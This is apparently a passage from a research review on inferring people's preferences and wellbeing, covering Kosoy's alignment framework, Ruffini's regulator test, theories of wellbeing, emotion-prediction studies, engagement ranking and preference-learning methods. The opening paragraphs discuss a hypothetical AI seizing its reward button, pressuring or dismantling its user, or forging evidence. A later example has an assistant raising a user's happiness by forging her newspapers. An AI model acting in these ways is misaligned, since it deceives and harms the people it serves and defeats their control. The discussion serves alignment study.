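A system that learns from a reward button could seize the button or pressure the person who presses it. Soto says that Kosoy's plan makes such tampering impossible because the plan has no button. The system's target is set by the program that ran in the user's head before the system started. Burning the user's diaries or taking her apart wouldn't change which program had run, and the system would only know less about it. Forging a diary wouldn't help the system either, since it would know that the diary was forged.

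This removes a motive for tampering, but the system could still be wrong. A relative could forge the diary, and the system might believe it. The argument also assumes that designers can make a system care about the program that really ran rather than the evidence for it. Soto notes that the plan needs, among other things, a very specific top-level architecture, and that the system would have to fit into it without losing much of its ability.

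Faked evidence is more worrying if it could include the whole visible world. The system looks for simple hypotheses, and some simple universes may contain beings who simulate the system's surroundings to influence what it does. The hypothesis that the system is in such a simulation could be shorter than a full description of our own universe. If the system came to believe it, it might mistake the simulators for its user and serve them.

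Kosoy's main defence is the conjecture that two agents using Kosoy's framework will reach similar conclusions if they have similar starting beliefs and share most of their evidence. An ordinary learning system treats its own observations as special. A powerful system might therefore reason that simulators would take more interest in it than in its user, and end up with beliefs the user would reject. In Kosoy's framework, a hypothesis describes the universe from outside and gives nobody a special place in it. To fool a system that is watching its user closely, the simulators would have to simulate the user too, so she would have just as much reason to believe in them. If the conjecture holds, the system would act only on hypotheses that the user could accept and in which she is still the user.

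The simulators might need only a crude imitation of her, good enough for the camera but not detailed enough to count as an agent. Kosoy doubts that a crude imitation would fool the system, and suggests that if necessary the test for agents could accept crude imitations too, which would make it less strict about what counts as a person. The conjecture also applies only if humans reason like the agents in Kosoy's framework, and she says it is unclear whether they do. Nobody has proved the conjecture even for those agents.

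For some years the framework also had a strange restriction. The system could value the running of a computation but not object to it, so a user's wish to prevent suffering might have had no effect. Kosoy regarded this as by far the framework's biggest problem. A note added to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* now reports a seemingly satisfactory solution, and an April 2025 post presents a version of the framework without the restriction.

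The plan as a whole was still informal in 2023, when Kosoy placed it at the first of several stages between an idea and a working system. Recent papers by Kosoy and her collaborators deal with the learning theory behind it, such as guarantees for a learner who may give several answers at once. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians into the field, still lists precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" among the things researchers need.

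### What a drop in complexity reveals

Oesterheld and Kosoy both need a list of possible goals to compare. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, proposes a test that doesn't. An observer records what a system does with a regulator switched on, records it again with the regulator off, and compares the Kolmogorov complexities of the two records:

Δ = K(record with regulator off) − K(record with regulator on).

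If Δ is above zero, the regulator has made the record simpler. With the thermostat on, a winter of hourly temperatures stays close to 20 degrees and might compress to 500 bits. With it off, the room follows the weather and the record might compress to only 6,000 bits, which would make Δ 5,500 bits. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so Ruffini suggests running both records through the same compression program, repeating the comparison over many runs, and checking the results against those of a regulator that acts at random.

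Ruffini wants to show that a successful regulator must contain a model of its world. In an older engineering theorem, a controller that regulates perfectly has to contain a working copy of whatever generates the disturbances. An ordinary on-off thermostat lets the temperature wander a little and contains no such copy. Ruffini uses a weaker notion, on which a regulator contains a model if knowing the regulator shortens the description of the world. The number of bits saved is the shared information, M. The main theorem says that, given the record, the probability of any particular combination of world and regulator is at most a constant times

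2 to the power of (M − Δ).

So if the gap is large, any single explanation in which the two share little information is very improbable. Ruffini then concludes that M is unlikely to be much smaller than Δ, and that the probability halves with each bit by which M falls short of Δ.

That conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a radio broadcast takes a million bits to describe and silence takes almost none. Holding down a mute button then produces a gap of about a million bits, but "hold down the button" is a rule of perhaps 20 bits, so it can't share more than about 20 bits with anything. According to Ruffini's conclusion, this should almost never happen. The theorem correctly assigns a tiny probability to each exact combination of broadcast and button, but there are around 2 to the power of a million possible broadcasts, and together they make muting a likely explanation for the silence. Ruffini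 does warn in an appendix that a simple record from a single run proves little, and gives the example of a world that multiplies its output by whatever the regulator sends. A regulator that sends zeros makes the record trivial while containing almost no information about the world.

Ruffini also proves that the gap equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of the ratio of the first record's probability to the second's under a simplicity prior. On this basis, a regulator acts as if it were trying to make the record simple. Ruffini says this describes what the regulator does, and that nothing inside it needs to compute complexity. The result also barely narrows down what the regulator's goal is, since a thermostat set to 25 degrees produces as regular a record as one set to 20, and a heater that is stuck on might too.

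A large gap is therefore good evidence that something is making a record more regular, which is useful to know about a cell or an unfamiliar machine. But it is a poor guide to what people want, because people often want variety. A woman who spends her savings on travel leaves a far more complicated record than if she stayed in bed, so by this test she would be a failed regulator even if the journey was what she wanted.

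## From preferences to wellbeing

A woman may spend her savings on a trip that she wants and plans well, but enjoy very little of it. An observer who had inferred her preferences perfectly would know that she preferred going to staying at home. To judge how well she is doing, the observer would also need to know what happened on the trip, how she felt about it, or what it added to her life. Which of these matters depends on what wellbeing is, and philosophers disagree about that.

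*Hedonists* hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. According to *desire theories*, people do well when they get what they want, even if they never find out. In *objective-list theories*, several things make a life better whether or not the person wants them. These usually include happiness, friendship, knowledge and achievement.

Suppose a father wants above all for his son, who has emigrated, to be alive and happy. In one version, the son is thriving, but the father has heard that he is dead. In the other, the son is dead, and a kind relative forges cheerful letters from him.

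| Theory | What an observer has to find out | When the father is better off |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | How he feels, how strongly and for how long | When he gets the forged letters |
| Desire theory | What he wants and whether the world matches it | When his son is alive |
| Objective list | Which goods his life contains and how much each counts | Depends on the weights |

For a hedonist, the father's choices are only indirect evidence of his wellbeing, and his facial expressions or sleep might be better evidence. A desire theorist can use everything learned about what he wants through inverse reinforcement learning, but also needs data about the son, because no amount of data about the father can show whether his desires are satisfied. An objective list theorist needs facts about the father's friendships and achievements, plus a list of goods and their weights, which no data can supply.

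Desire theorists also have to decide which desires count. A boy wants to be a firefighter but would grow up to want to teach. If he became addicted to a drug instead, he might have stronger desires that were easier to satisfy, and a system that added up satisfied desires could rate that future highest. Giving more weight to his present desires avoids this result but might also count against his becoming a contented teacher.

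In ordinary life the theories mostly agree, because people tend to want things that please them and to be pleased by friends and success. An observer often does not need to choose between them. The choice matters most when someone has false beliefs, an addiction or unusual tastes, which is also when it is hardest to infer what they want.

### Happiness as believing that one's wants are fulfilled

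Oesterheld's *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models* (2018) starts from a view that combines desire and experience. On this view, called attitudinal hedonism, people are happy to the extent that they believe their preferences are fulfilled. The formula is the earlier one for preference satisfaction with a single term changed:

H(a) = Σ P(u | a) × E[u(h) | a]

Here *a* is the person's exact physical state at some moment, including the brain, and the sum runs over possible utility functions *u*. The earlier formula used the value of the actual history of the world, *h*, while the new one uses the expected value over all histories in which that physical state could occur. The rationale is that someone usually believes a forest is gone because they learned that it is gone, so what their brain state indicates about the world can stand in for what they believe.

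The paper's example is Anna, whose main goal in life is to preserve the environment. She has read books and statistics, visited the Arctic and talked to experts, all of which left traces in her brain. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 90 percent chance she values a history by the share of wild land that survives, and a 10 percent chance she is indifferent. Her memories make it 80 percent likely that a fifth of the land will survive and 20 percent likely that seven tenths will. The expected share is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.30, so her happiness is 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27. If a fifth actually survives, her welfare under the earlier formula is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

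Now suppose that Anna's family replaces her newspapers with forged good news, and the expected share rises to 0.8. Her happiness rises to 0.72, but her preference satisfaction stays at 0.18 because the forgeries save no trees. An assistant told to maximise her happiness could raise it much more easily by forging newspapers than by protecting forests.

An attitudinal hedonist can accept that Anna really is happier, but many people would still deny that her life is going well. Robert Nozick made this point in 1974 by imagining a machine that gives people any experience they like while they float in a tank, and asking whether anyone should plug in for life. Defenders of hedonism reply that reluctance may come from attachment to the way things are, since people told they are already in such a machine are much more likely to want to stay than others are to plug in. This weakens the objection,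 but someone who devotes her life to forests presumably wants the forests to exist, not just to believe that they do.

The formula can also misrepresent what Anna believes. It averages over every history that could have produced her brain, including those in which someone forged the newspapers. If families often forged newspapers, good news would be weak evidence of healthy forests, and the formula would give her a lower score even though she suspected nothing. This happens because it measures what a perfect reasoner could infer from her brain, and people do not reason perfectly about what is in their own heads.

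Oesterheld acknowledges this problem with the example of Bob, who knows enough about local accident rates to work out that his chance of dying in a car crash next year is 0.01 percent. Like most people, Bob ignores such rates and thinks he drives better than average, so he believes the chance is 0.0001 percent. He feels safer than his evidence justifies and is happier than the formula implies. A better version would need to identify the reasoning Bob's brain carries out, but how to interpret a physical system as a computation is an unsolved problem. One could instead infer beliefs from actions, for instance that someone who tries to open a box thinks there is something good inside. But that only works if the observer already knows what the person considers good, as with the man who walked to the closed café.

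The formula also treats old and new beliefs alike, although winning the lottery makes people very happy at first and knowing that they are rich adds much less to their happiness later. Mayank Daswani and Jan Leike proposed in 2015 that a reinforcement-learning program is happy when its rewards and observations turn out better than it expected. Applying this to Anna would mean comparing her beliefs today with those she held yesterday, but a purely physical description doesn't identify which of yesterday's brains was hers. Oesterheld also suggests giving more weight to whatever she is thinking about now.

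### Choosing the option that seems less happy

Economists use the term *decision utility* for the values that explain a person's choices and *experienced utility* for how good the results feel. People's forecasts of how they will feel, or *predicted utility*, come in between. The survey in which choices matched forecasts of happiness 83 percent of the time compared the first with the last. The average conceals large differences between decisions, as the answers from students at Cornell University show:

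| Option A or option B | Chose the option they thought happier | Thought A happier but chose B | Thought B happier but chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| An apple or an orange | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| Going home for Thanksgiving or saving the airfare | 83% | 12% | 5% |
| More sleep or more income | 75% | 23% | 1% |
| A sociable college or a selective one | 75% | 22% | 3% |
| Following a passion or a practical career | 62% | 35% | 3% |

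These figures exclude students who expected no difference in happiness. Benjamin and colleagues included the fruit choice as a check on their method, since little besides enjoyment is at stake. If the other mismatches came from careless answers, they should also have split about evenly, but in the last row more than ten times as many students chose the career against their forecast as chose the passion against it.

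UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* raises the possibility that choices like those students' are not mistakes, and that scientists have misread what people want. The survey doesn't rule this out. A system that learned from the students' choices could correctly infer that they want practical careers but wrongly conclude that they expect to be happiest in them.

The gap also matters when economists put a price on clean air or safety from floods, because some do so by comparing its effect on reported happiness with the effect of extra income. In all seven of the survey's trade-offs involving money, people gave money more weight when choosing than when forecasting happiness. If real choices and real happiness differ in the same way, this method will put a higher price on clean air than people would be willing to pay. The size of the gap also depends on the question.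 Among patients in a Denver waiting room, asking which option would make them more satisfied with life gave the closest match to choice, with 11 percent of answers conflicting with what they chose.

### Paying people to leave social media

Forecasts can be wrong, so it is better to change what people do and then ask them how they feel. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which researchers paid Facebook and Instagram users to deactivate their accounts in the weeks before the 2020 US presidential election. Each participant used one of the platforms for at least 15 minutes a day and had agreed to leave it for $25 a week. A randomly chosen 27 percent were offered $150 to stay away for six weeks, and the rest were offered $25 to stay away for only the first week. Afterwards, both groups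 said how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Fall in daily use of the platform's app | 37 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Fall in daily use of all phone apps | 9 minutes | No clear change |
| Improvement in mood, in standard deviations | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Where that would move the median user | 52.4th percentile | 51.6th percentile |

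A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread. Averaged over the two platforms and three questions, the effect is equivalent to 3.8 percent of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". An average psychological treatment, such as a course of mindfulness, improves wellbeing by about 0.27 standard deviations, so leaving Facebook improved it a little over a fifth as much. The Facebook result is very unlikely to be chance. The Instagram result is less certain, because it is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the many outcomes the project tested. Women aged 18 to 24 improved by 0.111 standard deviations without Instagram, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

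Before the experiment, about 90 percent of the participants used their platform on any given day. Even if the platforms made them feel worse, the effects are small, and people may put up with a slightly lower mood to follow the news or keep up with friends. Participants also spent most of the time they saved on other apps, so the experiment compares Facebook and Instagram with apps such as YouTube and TikTok more than with life away from a screen. The group that stayed away longer received $125 more, which might have improved their mood slightly. Fewer than 1 percent of the people invited completed the study, so the results may not apply to users who would never give up the platform for $25 a week.

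Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week. None lasted more than four weeks, and the largest had 1,955 participants. The smallest estimate was an improvement of 0.02 standard deviations among 151 people, too small to distinguish from no effect. The direction of the new results is therefore not surprising. The effect of whole groups of friends quitting social media together is still unknown.

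Another of their findings matters more for estimating wellbeing from behavioural records. When they analysed their data in standard ways that don't use the random assignment, the results differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions. Unhappy people may use an app more because they are unhappy, or less because they have stopped seeing friends who use it. A company with years of phone logs and mood surveys could therefore still be wrong about how its app affects people.

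### Deciding which choices count

Behavioural welfare economics studies how to judge what is good for people whose choices conflict. Bernheim argues that inferring wellbeing from choices and measuring it directly both run into serious conceptual difficulties. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) therefore define welfare in terms of choice itself, treating choices as a guide to welfare "because they are choices, not because they reflect something else".

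They describe each decision by the options on offer and an *ancillary condition*, a feature of the situation that can affect the choice but that a policymaker shouldn't care about in itself. Examples include the order of a menu and the time at which someone has to decide. Hunger doesn't count, because it changes what the food is worth to the person eating it. One option is *unambiguously chosen* over another if the person never picks the second when the first is available.

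Suppose the woman in the restaurant orders dessert when she decides in the evening but declines it when she has to decide that morning. Neither option is unambiguously chosen over the other. If she never takes yesterday's stale cake when she could have a fresh dessert or nothing, both of those are unambiguously chosen over the cake. The method therefore supports throwing away the cake, but it doesn't show whether she is better off with a fresh dessert or none.

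These verdicts can't form a cycle the way the trustees' votes on restaurants did. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, someone offered all three could not choose any of them, but the framework assumes that people always choose something. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any criterion that settles more comparisons must overrule some of the person's choices.

Excluding some choices can produce more verdicts, but there must be a good reason to exclude them. Their preferred reason is that the person misunderstood the options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look left, see an empty road and step in front of a car coming from the right, but this doesn't show that they wanted to be hit. Evidence of a misunderstanding can come from something other than the choice itself, such as a quiz, an eye test or a brain scan. In earlier work on addiction, the same economists argued that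 cues associated with a drug disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward. They would exclude what an addict chooses when the cues are present and look at other choices, such as commitments made in advance.

They are less happy with other ways of settling conflicts. One is to ask the woman at noon whether her morning or her evening choice should count, but at noon she is also some way from the dessert trolley, so her answer would hardly be neutral. Another is to go by whatever she chooses most often. That would favour dessert if she decides in the evening on thirty days and in the morning on one, but people may think most clearly in rare situations.

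In a later restatement, Bernheim explains the point about misunderstanding with two closed boxes. A shopper likes bananas best, then apples, then pears. She takes the yellow box because she remembers bananas in it, but it holds pears, and the red one holds apples. Her choice of box is a poor guide to her welfare, while her choice between fruits she can see is a good one. Researchers in the field commonly define mistakes as choices that conflict with true preferences, and true preferences as whatever people choose when they make no mistakes, which is circular. Looking for misunderstandings helps with this problem because an analyst can find one without knowing which fruit the shopper likes.

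This test excludes desserts ordered in the mistaken belief that the sorbet has no sugar. It keeps those ordered by a woman who knows how badly she will sleep, and it also keeps her refusals in the morning. The method therefore can't be used to decide which choice to follow in cases of temptation, where one would most want help. It is better to admit this than to hide an arbitrary judgement in a model, but a waiter still has to decide whether to offer her dessert.

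The method also doesn't estimate how anyone feels. A student who understands both careers and consistently picks the practical one counts as better off with it, even if years of boredom follow. Bernheim doesn't see this as a problem, partly because he doubts that people have an overall level of wellbeing in their heads to measure. At any moment a person may be worried about money, pleased with a glass of wine and irritated by a mosquito bite, and may weigh these up only when a choice or a survey question requires it. He treats reports of happiness as an aid to predicting what people would choose if they understood their options.

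Benthall and Shekman (2023) approach the problem from law in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*. They consider AI systems with the duties of a fiduciary, someone such as a doctor or trustee who must act in a client's best interests. People may want a fiduciary when they can't act in their own best interests, so their behaviour alone is a poor guide to those interests. Benthall and Shekman suggest combining it with stated preferences and measurements of wellbeing, although general wellbeing is a noisy signal about any one service. For example, a client may be satisfied with her life even if her pension is badly invested.

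### Estimating feelings from video, text and phones

Researchers usually measure wellbeing with questionnaires, but some have tried to predict people's feelings without asking them. In one large attempt, *How Would The Viewer Feel?* (2022), Mazeika, Tang and colleagues had online workers watch about 61,000 short silent video clips and mark which of 27 emotions each clip evoked most strongly. About 13 people rated each clip. The best model's top guess was among the three strongest emotions for 68.9 percent of new clips, compared with 35.7 percent for always guessing amusement.

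In a second task, models had to pick the more pleasant of two clips. The best model was right 86.7 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. It put three or four clips in the right order 44.6 percent of the time, against 17 percent for guessing. Without first being trained to recognise human actions, the model got only 63.4 percent of pairs right. The researchers had kept only pairs on which at least eight of nine workers agreed, so even the best model got about one pair in eight wrong when almost all viewers gave the same answer.

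These results come from 2022 models, so they are weak evidence of what current systems can do. The study's design also has limits that a better model wouldn't remove. The model receives no information about the viewer, so it can learn that most people enjoy watching a puppy, but not that a particular viewer's dog died last week. The test used new clips, but the ratings came from the same kind of online workers as in training, so the scores don't show how well the method works for other people or in other countries. Mazeika and colleagues say that their labels may not be accurate for individuals or across a broad range of cultures, and they discourage using the labels in deployed systems.

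Programs that analyse text can predict different things. Some identify the emotion that a piece of writing expresses, which may not be what the writer feels. For example, someone having a bad day may send a cheerful message. Other programs score how pleasant a described situation, such as missing a train, would be. Like the video models, these estimate how people in general would react.

Phone records at least concern one person. In the deactivation experiments, more than a quarter of participants let the researchers track their phone use. The logs showed how they spent their time on the phone, but information about mood still came from the survey. A program that estimated mood from such logs would need to be trained on survey answers like these, and its accuracy would be easy to overestimate. If five of ten people are usually cheerful and five are usually gloomy, a program trained on their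 odd-numbered days and tested on the even ones can do well by recognising each phone and repeating its owner's usual answer. It might be useless for an eleventh person, and it would miss the week when one of the cheerful five became depressed. A fair test would use people, and preferably whole towns, left out of the training data, and would also check whether the estimates follow changes in each person's mood over time.

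### Checking the estimates

Both the video study and the deactivation experiments measure accuracy against what people say they feel. This may be acceptable if a program uses a few thousand people's answers to make estimates for millions of others, provided the answers are right and the others are similar to the people who answered.

Agreement with self-reports can be surprisingly weak evidence of agreement with feelings. Suppose that reports have a correlation of 0.7 with how people really feel, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and that a program's estimates have a correlation of 0.7 with the reports. The correlation between the estimates and the feelings must then lie within

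0.7 × 0.7 ± √((1 − 0.7²) × (1 − 0.7²)) = 0.49 ± 0.51,

which is anywhere from −0.02 to 1. The program might have picked up the feelings and none of the errors in the reports, or it might have learned only how people answer questionnaires. For example, if men understate their sadness and the program can tell from a phone that its owner is a man, it will score better by understating his sadness too.

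Researchers do test their questions. In the deactivation experiments, answers about happiness, depression and anxiety were consistent with one another and related to other measures of emotion as expected. But people can be consistently wrong, and participants who knew they were in a study of leaving social media might also have reported the improvement they thought the researchers wanted. Having both groups deactivate for at least a week reduced the risk of this bias, but Allcott and colleagues say they can't rule it out.

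Early thermometers posed a similar problem, since people first checked them against what felt hot. They came to trust thermometers over their own skin because different instruments agreed and gave steady readings in melting ice. Estimates of feelings could become somewhat trustworthy in the same way if they drew on several kinds of evidence with different weaknesses. If a model's estimates of how good people felt, based on their phone records, rose when people in pain received an effective painkiller and fell when it wore off, that would be a reason to believe the estimates, even if the model had never been trained on reports about pain.

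A hedonist should welcome such a test. It would be less useful on other theories of wellbeing, because the father with the forged letters would sincerely report that he was content, and a perfect estimate of his mood would miss the death of his son. If Bernheim is right about how people form overall judgements, there is also a limit to what any estimate of overall wellbeing could measure. Moments of pleasure and irritation would be real, but a program that gave someone a single score would be predicting the answer she would give if asked, or using weights that somebody else had chosen.

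Such estimates are most needed when nobody can give a reliable answer, as with very young children or people with severe dementia. Bernheim and Rangel suggest basing decisions for them on the choices of similar people who can still decide for themselves. They recognise that this would not work for someone whose feelings are also unusual, such as a person paralysed by an anxiety attack, because a calm person's choices would not suit them. They would instead work out what a competent person with the same feelings would choose, which requires knowing what those feelings are.

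## Systems that infer preferences from everyday records

Most systems that learn from people's behaviour today use records of what people click, watch, write or say to guess what they want, but don't estimate their wellbeing. Social media companies have done this for years with clicks and viewing time. More recently, researchers have tried it with drafts, emails, screenshots and conversations, because language models can read them.

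### Clicks as revealed preference

A social media service has far more posts than anyone will look at, so it has to rank them, usually by predicting what the user would do with each one. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content…*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report that Twitter's ranking algorithm in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

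A service can combine such predictions by giving each action a weight. Suppose a like counts for 1 point and a reply for 10. A pleasant post with a 40 percent chance of a like and a 0.5 percent chance of a reply scores 0.45. An infuriating post with a 10 percent chance of a like and a 5 percent chance of a reply scores 0.6, so the service ranks it first, even if the likely reply is a complaint about seeing the post.

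Ranking by engagement applies revealed preference to clicks, since it assumes that people engage with what they want to see. Giving a reply ten times the weight of a like also assumes that someone who replies to an item wants to see it ten times as much as someone who likes it.

### One user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how even a company that cares only about making its users happy can misread their behaviour. They compare the company to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

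In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, which they call system 1 and system 2. She looks at items one at a time. After each item, her impulsive self wants another with probability *p*, and if it does, she continues without making a decision. Otherwise her reflective self decides whether to stay. Each item gives her reflective self an average value of *v* while it is still interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability *q*. Every item also takes time that would be worth *W* to her elsewhere.

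A visit therefore has two phases. The first lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains her *v* − *W* per item. In the second, she has had enough but her impulsive self may keep her there, for *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each of them loses her *W*. Adding the phases gives

Items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

Her reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and does so only if it expects the visit to be worthwhile. If an item is worth 1.5 and her time is worth 1, different feeds have these effects:

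| Feed | q | p | Items per visit | Value of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.929 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Harder to put down | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.9 | 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| Hardest | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0, because she stays away | 0 |

A company that sees only the length of her visits can't tell the second feed from the third, although one made her visits better and the other made them nearly worthless. If the company keeps making the feed harder to put down, her engagement rises until she suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when nothing else about the feed changes, the version with the most engagement is always worth nothing to her. This could explain why people who delete their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

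Items that are hard to put down can also be more enjoyable. Suppose *v* rises by 0.04 for every 0.1 increase in *p*. The value of a visit then rises from 5 to a peak of 6, when *p* is 0.5 and she looks at 11 items. After that, engagement keeps growing to nearly 19 items while the value falls to zero. More engagement therefore means a more valuable visit only up to 11 items, and the company can't see whether it has passed that point.

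One way around this is to track whether people come back. In the model, only the reflective self opens the app, so returning is better evidence of value than staying. Milli and colleagues mention a recommender that Arpit Agarwal and others based on this idea. The approach would work less well for someone who opens the app out of habit whenever her phone buzzes.

The model assumes that users correctly predict how much a visit will be worth, so on average no user in it would be better off without the app. People who misjudge how long they will stay could be better off without it, which would fit the slight improvement in mood among those paid to leave Facebook. Kleinberg and colleagues also state that they treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's actual ones, which is a normative assumption.

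### Asking users about their feeds

Milli and colleagues compared engagement ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each user followed, mixed the two sets, and asked the user questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

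Overall, users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than the newest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets lower than the newest political tweets, by 0.18. Its political tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Across all tweets, the algorithm's selection expressed more hostility to the other political side and left readers feeling worse about that side. Readers also felt more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, the four emotions in the survey.

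Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. So on politics, the usual test of revealed preference favoured the algorithm, while users' own ratings favoured the plain list. The overall result is more favourable to engagement ranking, but a gain of 0.06 is tiny for a system that had so much data about each user.

The researchers then reordered each user's roughly twenty tweets by that user's ratings and kept the top ten. This feed contained less anger and hostility, but nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. A feed based on what people say they want might therefore show them less content they disagree with. Using hostility to break ties between equally rated tweets largely avoided this.

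This feed ranked tweets using people's answers about those same tweets. A real service would have to predict the answers for millions of unrated tweets, and the study doesn't show how well that would work. About half of the twenty tweets came from the engagement algorithm, so there may have been few civil posts from the other side to choose from. The participants were online workers, younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

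In *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!*, Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018) imagine a meeting of technology executives debating how to measure what users want if clicks are a poor measure. One would track engagement but occasionally ask users whether they are doing what they most want to be doing. Another would have users review their past activity and aim to minimise their regret. A third trusts neither approach and would learn from older, wiser users. The three disagree about whose judgement should count, even though they could all have the same data.

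### Learning from what people write

The same paper describes a 1960s program by Warren Teitelman that corrected what users typed to match its guess at what they meant. Critics said that in practice it did "what Teitelman means". A language model that infers how someone likes to write could make a similar mistake by attributing its own habits to the user.

CIPHER, an early method, learns from edits. An assistant drafts an email, the user corrects it, and a language model describes the preference that would explain the corrections. But a user who leaves a draft alone may be happy with it or too tired to fix it, and the draft can also influence how the user writes afterward.

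*PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) learns instead from texts the user has written without help. Suppose a user has summarised a news article. The assistant first summarises the same article using any preferences it has already inferred. A language model compares the two summaries and proposes a preference to explain the difference, such as "write as if the events could happen, with emojis". The assistant tries again with this instruction, and the model revises the proposal if the new summary still differs from the user's. It does this up to three times.

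Next, the model splits the proposal into parts, here "use conditional expressions" and "use emojis", and checks each part against the user's other texts. It scores each text from −2, if the text strongly contradicts the part, to 2, if it strongly confirms it. If the conditionals score 2, 1 and 1, their average is 1.33 and the method keeps them. If the emojis score 1, −1 and 0, their average is 0, which is below the threshold of 0.25, so the method drops them. This way, the method can drop a wrong guess about emojis and still keep a correct one about conditionals.

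The researchers first tried this in a small grid world, where simulated users collected objects with colours and shapes they liked. An agent using the inferred preferences got about 69 percent of the benefit it could have got from knowing the true ones. An agent trained to copy the users' moves got almost no benefit from the five examples it saw.

For the writing tests, GPT-4o played users with invented preferences, such as writing in the style of a screenplay. In Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, a successor called PROSE allows up to five revisions and averages the results over four language models. Another model scored how well each new text matched the user's true preferences, from −2 to 2:

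| What the assistant used | PREDICT, summaries | PREDICT, emails | PROSE, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | −1.49 | −1.07 | −1.00 |
| CIPHER's description | −0.58 | −0.04 | 0.14 |
| The new method's description | 0.78 | 1.10 | 1.07 |
| The user's past texts | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.37 |
| Description and past texts | 1.32 | 1.64 | 1.49 |
| The true preferences | 1.68 | 1.84 | 1.83 |

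The new descriptions are much better than CIPHER's, but showing the assistant the user's past texts works as well or better. However, a user can read and correct the descriptions, and they take up about a tenth as much of the prompt as the past texts. The checking step helped only a little, partly because the preferences it removed rarely affected the text.

PROSE also produces better text without describing the user's preferences much more accurately. On a separate score for how closely a description resembled the true preferences, PROSE got 1.49 and the better version of CIPHER got 1.46, while the true preferences scored 3.87. If a user wanted summaries in the style of a tweet, the model might infer only that they like emojis and hashtags. The next summary would look right even with this incomplete description. But an assistant that had learned only about hashtags could add them to a page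 of prose when the user wanted something short.

In a small trial, 16 people compared texts based on past examples alone with texts based on both the examples and the description. They preferred the texts that used both 69 percent of the time, but the researchers had made up the preferences the texts were written for. Both methods also rely on people writing the way they want to write, so a man who rambles in every email and wishes he didn't would get an assistant that writes rambling emails.

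### Statements about a person from their screen

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that applies language models to what appears on a person's screen. The system turns screenshots or emails into statements about the user, each with a level of confidence. After seeing a wedding invitation, it might record with full confidence that the user is invited to a wedding, and with 40 percent confidence that the user needs a suit. It also estimates how quickly each statement will go out of date and revises related statements as more evidence arrives.

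An example in the paper shows how much interpretation this can involve. The system had recorded, with a confidence of 6 out of 10, that a user looked at ice cream recipes while writing. After the user sent a recipe to a colleague during a meeting, it recorded, with a confidence of 10, that ice cream recipes regularly distracted the user. "Distracted" implies that the user wanted to be working. But the user may have preferred looking at recipes, and two observations are not enough to tell.

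Eighteen people ran the system on their last 200 emails and judged ten of its statements each. They marked 76 percent as accurate, including every statement with the highest confidence. A simpler version that never looked back at old emails did about as well, at 74 percent. The researchers point out that accuracy alone is easy to achieve, since "is using a computer" would always be right. When participants compared the two versions, they preferred the full version's statements.

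The comparison with zodiac signs suggests a problem with the test, because one of the statements marked as correct, "Values their privacy", would suit almost anyone. In a stricter test, participants would try to pick out their own statements from a set that included statements generated for other participants.

The paper also describes the confidence levels as well calibrated, based on their Brier score, which is the average squared error, so lower is better. The score on emails was 0.17. Giving every statement a confidence of 76 percent would have scored 0.18, so the individual levels added very little. In a later trial, five people let the system watch their screens for five days. They judged 79 percent of statements accurate, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 for saying 50 percent every time. Most of the error came from underconfidence, which is safer than overconfidence,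 but an assistant that relied on these numbers would often hold back when it was right.

Some of the statements concerned wellbeing. The system inferred that one participant was unhappy at work and that another might be stressed by unread emails, and both participants marked these as correct. It also inferred that one of them enjoyed planning trips, so it offered ideas for a honeymoon rather than trying to plan it. This is encouraging, because a system that assumed people want only finished plans would have taken over something the participant liked doing. However, an inbox also contains what other people want from its owner, and the system mistook the bait in a phishing email for information about the recipient.

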